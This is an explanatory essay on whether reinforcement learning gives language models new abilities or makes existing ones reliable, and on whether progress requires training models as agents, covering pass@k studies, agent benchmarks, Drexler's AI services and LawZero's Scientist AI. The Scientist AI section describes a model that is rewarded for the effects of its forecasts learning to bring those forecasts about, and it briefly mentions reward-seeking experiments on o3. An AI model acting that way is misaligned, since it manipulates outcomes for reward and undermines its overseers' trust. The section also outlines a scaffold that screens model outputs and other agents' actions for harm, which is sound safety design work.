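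Later experiments on mathematics mostly show that RL improves reliability, but they differ on whether it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score by 2.1 points, but that the original model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that RL raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They still conclude that RL only made existing knowledge easier to use, partly because the model's internal activity did not distinguish faulty from sound reasoning any better after training.

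### Longer training and wider search

The main early reply to Yue and colleagues was ProRL, a 2025 method that continued RL for thousands of steps. It expanded the model's abilities most clearly on puzzles that the base model did badly on, such as recognising shapes made of letters. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), several of whom had helped develop ProRL, reported in *BroRL* that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. When they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 16 to 512, the 1.5-billion-parameter model began to improve again.

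Sampling more attempts per training problem could help because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If it solves a problem 0.5% of the time, the pass@k formula gives an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts and a 92% chance in a group of 512. Some of the apparent limits of RL may therefore come from how little the model explores.

Rewarding partial solutions can help a model learn even when none of its attempts fully succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no solutions could appear in the pretraining data. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions.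 For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its score rose abruptly to 100%.

Failing all 12,800 attempts implies an average success rate below roughly 0.02%, so this is a strong case of RL creating an ability in practice. The conditions were favourable, and included partial credit and many similar puzzles. The trained models also handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but they did badly where a problem needed a different kind of idea. Sun and colleagues say that RL mostly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the training methods are weaker.

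The effect of RL also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after SFT on the same questions raised only the first-attempt score, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint also raised pass@32. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover like the one Yue and colleagues found. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of chess, found both effects in one model. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened good moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred, and on hard ones it brought out good moves that had been nearly absent.

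One of the largest gaps at high k comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed 1 that the SFT model solved. But SFT can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, so the model before SFT might have solved some of those 33.

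### Tasks with tools

Yue and colleagues tested only single-turn RL and suggested that training with an environment might give different results. Feedback between actions may let an agent find combinations of steps that it would miss in a single reply.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They trained one copy with RL and another to imitate expert searches, using the same 200 questions for both. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

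| Problems | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on dependent searches, but the evidence is thin. After RL, the agent solved five of these problems that it hadn't solved before and no longer solved one that it had. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time also has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the agent may already have been able to solve some of the five before RL. Its first-attempt score fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, which is unusual after RL.

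The comparison with imitation is stronger, because the RL-trained copy solved nine dependent-search problems that the imitation-trained copy didn't, and missed only one that the imitation-trained copy solved. The imitation-trained copy also tried fewer different sequences of searches, about 15 per problem compared with 46 for the RL-trained copy.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for RL in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on tasks including function calls, database queries and programs that the model revises after seeing test results. The RL-trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts rose to 128, both on these tasks and on Terminal-Bench. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite in single replies.

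Both studies started with models that Alibaba had already post-trained, so they show what further RL added. They can't show whether the original base models could have solved the same tasks with suitable prompts and enough attempts.

### Why reliability counts for more in long tasks

Small differences in reliability become large over many steps. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability q, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is q^n:

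| Success per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 69 steps |

The last column resembles METR's time horizon. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% can handle tasks five times as long, even though it could already do every step. Benchmarks that count successful attempts will show this as a large gain in capability.

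Real agents can often undo their mistakes, so the calculation underestimates how often they succeed. If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of them, lasting errors affect only 1% of steps, and it finishes a 20-step task about 82% of the time if it has enough turns for the repairs.

RL seems to work partly by helping models recover from errors. When Zhu and colleagues put models before and after RL in identical situations, the trained model chose the better next action in only 47% of cases in programming and 43% in a grid game. After the researchers introduced an error, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases in both. Starting from these errors, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

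Recovery takes extra turns. With eight attempts and the full allowance of turns, RL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's programming score from 48.3% to 59.0%, but with a quarter of the turns, RL lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2%. Varying the number of turns during training removed this weakness. The score rose to 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and to 61.2% with all of them.

As with Nanbeige's model, some failures of the model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) had little to do with poor reasoning. Early checkpoints got stuck in loops at the command line, for example by repeatedly interrupting a program that was only slow. SFT removed nearly all the loops. The model learned to wait for the terminal during RL, and SFT then made it do so more consistently.

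Failed attempts at software repair can also come close to success. When Mehta and colleagues examined 83 failed runs by Kimi K2.7 Code before their RL training, the median run had passed 86% of the tests that the repair was supposed to fix. This fits the view that RL makes agents more reliable, since much of the work was already correct. The evidence is not conclusive, because the remaining tests may require something the model would get wrong every time.

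### Whether sampling a base model is a realistic alternative

For a short mathematics problem, taking 64 samples from a base model is a practical alternative to RL if a program can check the answers. Repeated sampling is much less practical for a long sequence of actions. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would need about 85,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of completing a 200-step task at least once. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would need about 21. The first agent has the ability as pass@k measures it, but would be of little practical use.

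Zhu and colleagues measured a related effect on Terminal-Bench. The original model gave the trained model's individual actions broadly similar probabilities to its own actions, but it gave whole successful trajectories a far lower probability than the trained model did. The difference in log probability reached about 228, or a factor of roughly 10^99. That figure greatly overstates how much harder the tasks were for the original model, because it applies to the exact wording of one trajectory, including the reasoning, and many other trajectories would also succeed.

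Extra attempts also help less if an agent keeps failing in the same way. Liu and Qian (2026) studied this in *Reach or Solve?*, using a simulated household and two agents, one trained with SFT and a version of it also trained with RL. One agent worked until the task was exactly two actions from completion, and then either the same agent or the other one continued from an identical copy of that situation. Attempts that never got that far counted as failures.

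| Agent that started the task | SFT agent finished | RL agent finished |
|---|---|---|
| SFT agent | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| RL agent | 48.3% | 79.2% |

The SFT agent got within two actions of success in 13.3% of attempts, and the RL agent did so in 82.5%. Allowing more actions didn't close the gap, since the RL agent reached that point more often within 8 actions than the SFT agent did within 48. When the SFT agent fell short of that point, it was almost always stuck in a loop. But it could finish the task in 59% of cases when the RL agent had done the first part. The SFT agent therefore had much of the ability needed for the last steps but rarely got far enough to use it. Liu and Qian ran each agent only four times per task, so they can't show how many tasks the SFT agent would have solved with hundreds of attempts.

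Even if sampling produces a success, someone has to identify it. A developer with hidden tests can pick out the one working repair among 64, but a user often has no such tests. When an action can't be undone, the agent may get only one attempt, so its first-attempt score matters much more than pass@64.

### What pretraining limits and what RL supplies

If RL mainly makes abilities reliable, pretraining largely sets what a model can do, but the progress since 2024 may still have depended on RL to make models useful. For example, a base model that could repair software only occasionally would have been a poor product, and RL could have made it a useful one without teaching it any new steps.

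RL depends on what the model can already do. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) applied agentic RL directly to an 8-billion-parameter model that performed poorly on agentic tasks, and after training the model solved only 1% of a set of software problems. RL worked much better after a moderate amount of SFT. Shen and colleagues found that language models with longer pretraining improved faster under RL on mathematics and reached higher scores. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tries to loosen this dependence by having one copy of a model search for unusual solutions while a second copy learns only from selected attempts. Rewarding novelty in a single model had damaged its existing abilities.

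Redwood Research asked in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) whether gains from RL would soon run out if RL only draws out abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues' results suggest there was still plenty of room for improvement. After RL, their model solved about 25% of the held-out problems on the first attempt, while its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Closing that 44-point gap would be a very large improvement, and by their definition it would require no new abilities.

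Greater reliability can also allow a model to learn harder tasks. Suppose a task needs two skills, and a model succeeds at each 5% of the time. It will complete the task in 0.25% of attempts, so RL with 16 attempts per problem will usually produce no successes to learn from. If RL on simpler tasks first raises each skill to 80%, the model will complete the combined task 64% of the time. A series of improvements in reliability could therefore produce what looks like a new ability compared with the base model. The gains Sun and colleagues found on recombined skills give this some support.

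All of these pass@k experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most used far less RL than frontier developers do. Ross Taylor argued in an interview with the AI newsletter Interconnects that most open research on reasoning since DeepSeek-R1 had used too little compute to show what matters. The improvement in *BroRL* from a wider search is consistent with that criticism, so the early finding that RL creates no new abilities may not apply to frontier training runs. There is better evidence that RL makes agents more reliable, because the improvement appears both in the trained agents' success rates and in how they recover from errors.

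## Whether further progress requires training models as agents

RL has made agents more reliable, but further gains may not require it. If agentic RL is technically necessary, a developer that gives it up will eventually stop making progress. If it is only cheaper than the alternatives, the developer can make the same progress by spending more. If developers keep using it only because of competition, one that stops will lose customers but could still build equally capable models.

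### Choosing what to learn from

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that being able to act makes an AI system better even at answering questions. He compared tool AIs, which supply information and leave all action to people, with agent AIs, which act on their own. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. Branwen thinks the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it to make these choices.

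Suppose a bug entered a program somewhere in its last 1,000 versions. Finding the version that introduced it usually takes hundreds of tests if versions are tested in random order. Repeatedly testing the middle of the range that contains the change takes about ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen cites a similar theoretical result for machine learning, in which choosing the examples for a simple problem reduces the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

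However, the halving rule takes only a few lines of code, and a developer can use it without training a model as an agent. A fixed program or a team of researchers can choose the data, and the model can then learn from the results by ordinary prediction. Agentic RL has an advantage mainly where good choices are too complicated to write down as rules.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in those games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most work.

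Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it compares the best possible systems rather than those a developer could train with the same budget. Branwen acknowledges that agents can take much more computation to train, and calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Frontier developers avoid that problem by pretraining first.

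### Experience after human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. An agent that acts in an environment produces new data, which can become more advanced as the agent improves. They expect strong models to outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic text.

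Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is evidence for learning both from checked outcomes and through interaction. They also cite DeepSeek's work on reasoning, but it is evidence only for learning from checked outcomes because it used single-turn RL.

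Silver and Sutton also point out that a model trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that moving beyond Newton required experiments. This is a good argument that progress needs new evidence, but a weaker one for training models as agents, because people ran those experiments and a model can learn the results from their records.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" claimed in 2025 that progress from supervised learning on human data was demonstrably slowing. That claim has held up only partly, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. Agent records in the training text may have contributed to the fall, in which case some of it came from experience rather than human data.

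Their forecast also goes well beyond current agentic RL. They expect agents that keep learning for months or years, with rewards based on measured effects such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. They argue that when a person scores an action in advance, the agent can't discover strategies that the person underrates.

The IBTimes UK article *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the company Induction Labs trained a model on experience it had discovered for itself. The model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out benchmark of terminal work, where users type commands as text. This suggests that self-directed exploration can produce useful training data. But a specialised model can beat a general one for many reasons, so a better test would compare this model with the same model trained on an equal amount of experience that people had chosen.

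### Learning during a task

Agents can also learn from an environment after training. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, measured this in *EdgeBench* (2026) with 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks took human experts 57 hours on average. An agent gets at least 12 hours for each task. It can run its own tests freely and submit its work to a hidden grader that returns scores or comments. In the main experiment, five models attempted each task three times.

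Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max the level that the score approaches, t_mid the time at which it reaches half that level, and β the steepness. With S_max at 60, t_mid at one hour and β at 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 50 after five and 55 after eleven. The gains of Claude Opus 4.8 shrank in much the same way, from 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours to 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth.

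The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation, and when fitted to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the run with a typical error of less than a point. ByteDance Seed calls this a scaling law. The close fit is not very surprising, because the best score so far can only rise and averaging over 134 tasks smooths it. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. Progress on single tasks was much more uneven. On one task that involved reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, an agent using GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point.

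A rising best score could also come from luck, since more time allows more attempts. To check, ByteDance Seed gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The continuous run averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six, so the agent was using what it had learned earlier in the run.

Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models' first attempts scored about equally, the score gain over two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the leading models shows the gain doubling about every three months. This trend covers only seven months, and it can't continue for long on these tasks, because first attempts score about 7 out of 100, which limits the gain to about 93 points.

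All these results concern how models are used, not how they are trained. The model's parameters stay the same during a run, and whatever it learns is stored in its context and files. Silver and Sutton's definition of RL includes this kind of adaptation, so by their definition the agents are doing RL even though nobody is training them.

The results don't show that agentic RL is necessary, since ByteDance Seed didn't compare models trained with and without it. Developers were expanding agentic training during the same months, so it probably contributed to the faster learning, but better base models and longer contexts could have too. Increasing Opus 4.8's context from 200,000 tokens to a million raised its score by 5.8 points at two hours and 4.4 at twelve. Running *EdgeBench* on one model saved before and after agentic RL would measure how much that training helps the model learn while working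 on a task.

### Services instead of a single agent

Some researchers argue that advanced AI doesn't have to be an agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes general intelligence as a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can keep improving without any single agent in charge. Its products include agents, but he doesn't think progress requires them.

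Drexler argues that people develop AI through many separate tasks, such as designing a network or finding a bug, each of which ends when someone delivers the result. Automating these tasks speeds up progress, and none of them requires a system with lasting goals of its own. He also separates learning from acting. In modern RL, many copies of a model act in parallel, and a training program pools their records to produce the next version. The copies themselves learn nothing by acting. This accurately describes GRPO.

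But Drexler expects RL to be useful for building services, and considers it plausible that learning general intelligence requires human-like experience of the world. He objects instead to the idea of an AI with broad, open-ended goals. A model that learned through agentic RL to repair software, and that stops when the repair is done, would fit his view well. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect progress without agentic RL.

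He also expected broad abilities to come mostly from combining specialised components, partly because skills transferred poorly between tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that he neglected foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services.) DeepSeek's V3.2 partly fits both views, since DeepSeek trained separate specialists and then used them to teach one general model.

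Research automation has partly followed Drexler's description. At Anthropic, AI systems do limited tasks for researchers, and METR tentatively attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. But coding agents trained with agentic RL do much of this work. Progress already seems to benefit from models that can act, though it may not need a single agent with lasting goals.

### Scientist AI

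The Scientist AI proposal excludes agentic RL from the training of its central model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the design with colleagues in 2025, and that June he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act), and aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how the training would work. The central model, called the Predictor, doesn't learn to continue text. It learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true:

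Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the question, and D is the training data. In LawZero's example, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

The data need preparation first. Direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems would enter as facts. Most other text would enter as a record that someone said it, with the source and date. For example, if an engineer comments that a function handles leap years correctly, the dataset would record that the engineer wrote this, and the Predictor would still have to estimate whether it is true. This is meant to teach the model what people say and want without teaching it to imitate them.

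A second component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor would estimate how likely these are to be true and combine the results into a better answer. The Explainer would therefore serve some of the functions of a chain of thought in current models.

Consequence-invariance, the rule that excludes agentic RL, requires that the training signal never depend on what happens after the model releases an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. A model rewarded for the effects of its forecasts could learn to do something similar. Agentic RL breaks this rule because the reward depends on what the model's actions did to the environment.

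Bengio and colleagues' conditions may allow something close to single-turn reasoning RL, because a program can score a mathematical answer by comparing it with one in a fixed dataset, and that score doesn't depend on anyone acting on the answer. If so, a Scientist AI could keep part of the method that produced o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The proposal doesn't describe the training in enough detail to determine whether the conditions allow this.

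An ordinary program, called the scaffold, would supply any agency the system needs. It would query the Predictor, select what to do with the answers and check them for danger. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% if the program releases an answer and 1% if it doesn't. Releasing it would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, from 0.01 to 0.43, so the program would withhold the answer. The same check could screen the actions of other companies' agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes this screening as Scientist AI's first job, and in that role it would work alongside agentic models, not replace them.

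So far the main published results are theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero acknowledges that its assumptions would benefit from empirical testing. In November 2026 Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A safety proof can't show that the Predictor would be as capable as a frontier model, and Bengio and colleagues make a separate argument about accuracy, which has its own premises.

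Getting new data could be the hardest part. If Branwen is right, a system that helps choose its own experiments will learn faster than one that doesn't. The scaffold could use the Predictor's answers to choose experiments, but if the results were then used for training, those answers would influence the Predictor's later training. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this kind of feedback. LawZero might therefore have to rely on data that people or other systems collect, which could slow its progress.

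### Single answers, proofs and experiments

Until at least mid-2025, models without much agentic training matched the frontier on questions with a single answer. o1 was the frontier when it came out, and its gains seem to have come mainly from single-turn RL. In July 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which it had trained mainly to reason. The model came within 2.3 ECI points of o3, released three months earlier, and within 5.2 of GPT-5, released a month later.

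Clean comparisons are much harder to find among newer models, because leading developers now routinely train their main models to use tools. A model that is strong on science questions in late 2026 has usually had both kinds of RL. The best indirect evidence suggests that agentic training did little to improve performance on these questions, since DeepSeek's science score barely changed while its models became much better at repairing software.

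Models that don't reason at length have done worse than those that do, as GPT-4.5 did compared with o1. A model that isn't trained as an agent would therefore probably need some form of long reasoning to compete.

In mathematics, the need for agentic training depends on the kind of problem. Single-turn RL was enough for large gains on competition problems with a definite answer. AlphaProof learned to write formal proofs by interacting with a checker, which is agentic by the narrow definition. A model with no multi-step training can also be used in a multi-step search, where a program prompts the model for many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and prompts it for variations. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that methods which generate and score large numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open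 for decades.

In such a search, the program handles the sequence of steps and the model only has to make good suggestions. A model trained with agentic RL might still make better use of the scores. Researchers could test this by running the same search with two versions of a model, one trained with agentic RL and one without.

This approach works less well in biology, where tests are slow, expensive and often inconclusive. If one candidate in 10,000 succeeds, testing all 10,000 costs $100 with a one-cent computer check but $10 million with a $1,000 laboratory experiment. Choosing the next experiment well then becomes very valuable, and Zitnik argues that AI systems will need to learn over time from sparse, delayed and noisy results.

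The conditions that seem to make a strong case for agentic RL also make it difficult, so it may be least practical in the sciences where interaction is most useful. If each round of experiments takes a week, a model that learns after every round gets only 52 updates a year. Developers would probably have to train on simulations or past laboratory records instead, or rely on what the model can learn in context.

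### Necessity, cost and competition

The evidence for technical necessity is weaker than for the other two ties. The 801 model became a competitive small agent without any RL of its own, although it learned from the records of stronger models. The case for necessity is strongest for a developer at the frontier with no better agent to copy. Even that developer could fine-tune its model on the model's own successful attempts, which is so similar to RL that the choice of algorithm may not matter much. It seems more likely that models need practice in environments with reliable scoring, whatever method developers use to train them on it.

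For many tasks, cost better explains the use of agentic RL. A developer can often replace it with repeated attempts, a search program or longer reasoning, but then pays for the extra computation on every task. Agentic RL therefore makes sense for a company with millions of users, while a laboratory with one hard problem would do better to spend its money on search. Ord's estimates suggest that agentic RL's cost advantage shrinks as each further improvement requires a much larger RL run.

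Competition pushes in the same direction. Customers want finished work, and a system that waits for people can't go faster than they do. Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, then automating everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast:

- If people take half the time, the limit is twice as fast.
- If they take a tenth, it is ten times as fast.

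As AI gets faster, people account for a larger share of the time a task takes, so companies have more reason to remove them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly says that AI companies are making their models agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also makes the stronger claim that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave like agents, whether or not developers intend it. The o3 experiments on reward-seeking give that claim limited support.

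Demand for agents gives developers a reason to let models act, but developers train models as agents only because doing so works better or costs less than the alternatives. The comparison of Kimi K2 with DeepSeek-R1 on software repair suggests that agentic training does work better or cost less.

Competition also affects what evidence is available. LawZero started with $40 million, while Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was more than 200 times as large. If developers don't fund non-agentic systems at close to frontier scale, the lack of a successful one is weak evidence that such systems can't work. Rules could also change developers' incentives, but some could encourage agentic training. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards RL.

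### More environments and the existing trend

Even if further progress depends on agentic RL, more of it may not speed progress up. Some people expected a jump in capability once developers had enough good RL environments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that developers have been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already includes the effect.

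Suppose the ECI rises by 14 points a year, and 4 of those points come from each year's new environments. A similar improvement in environments the next year would keep growth at 14 points, not raise it to 18. If developers stopped adding environments and nothing replaced them, growth would fall to 10. So agentic RL could be necessary to maintain the current pace without being a reason to expect a faster one.

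The ECI kept rising at a nearly steady pace while developers greatly expanded agentic training, which fits this argument. The argument would fail if the supply of environments suddenly grew much faster, which could happen if agents learned to build good environments themselves. Cursor's synthetic tasks show that the number of tasks can grow very quickly, but their quality is harder to increase.

### Whether a developer could go back

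Because developers now put agent trajectories into pretraining data, a new base model may have learned from agents before its own RL begins. It may therefore already be too late to separate further progress from agentic training.

A developer that has labelled its own agent records can leave them out of the next pretraining run and barely reduce the amount of text. In the 801 model, agent trajectories made up only about a quarter of one percent of the pretraining tokens. The new model would probably be somewhat less skilled as an agent, as Qin and colleagues' results suggest. The developer would also have to pay for a new pretraining run, because no one knows how to remove everything a finished model has learned from a particular kind of data.

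Agent-written material on the public internet is harder to remove, because people publish agents' code and documents under their own names and no filter will find them all. But a finished program contains few traces of the commands, errors and corrections that led to it, so a model probably learns more from it about programming than about acting as an agent. Models can learn more about that from complete logs, but these are easier to detect because their format is regular. A developer could also train only on text from before 2025 and let the model look up anything more recent.

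Bengio and colleagues' method might make removal unnecessary. An agent's log would enter the dataset as a record of what the agent did, and the Predictor would learn to forecast such behaviour without adopting it. If this works, a model could learn from agents' experience without becoming an agent, though its developers would still depend on others to train the agents that produced the logs.

Mixed training data are a more lasting problem for the evidence. If a company applied only single-turn RL to a new base model and the result matched the best agents, it still could not conclude that agentic RL was unnecessary, because the pretraining text would include agent trajectories. A convincing test would need a base model trained without those trajectories, and fine-tuning examples that no RL-trained agent had written.
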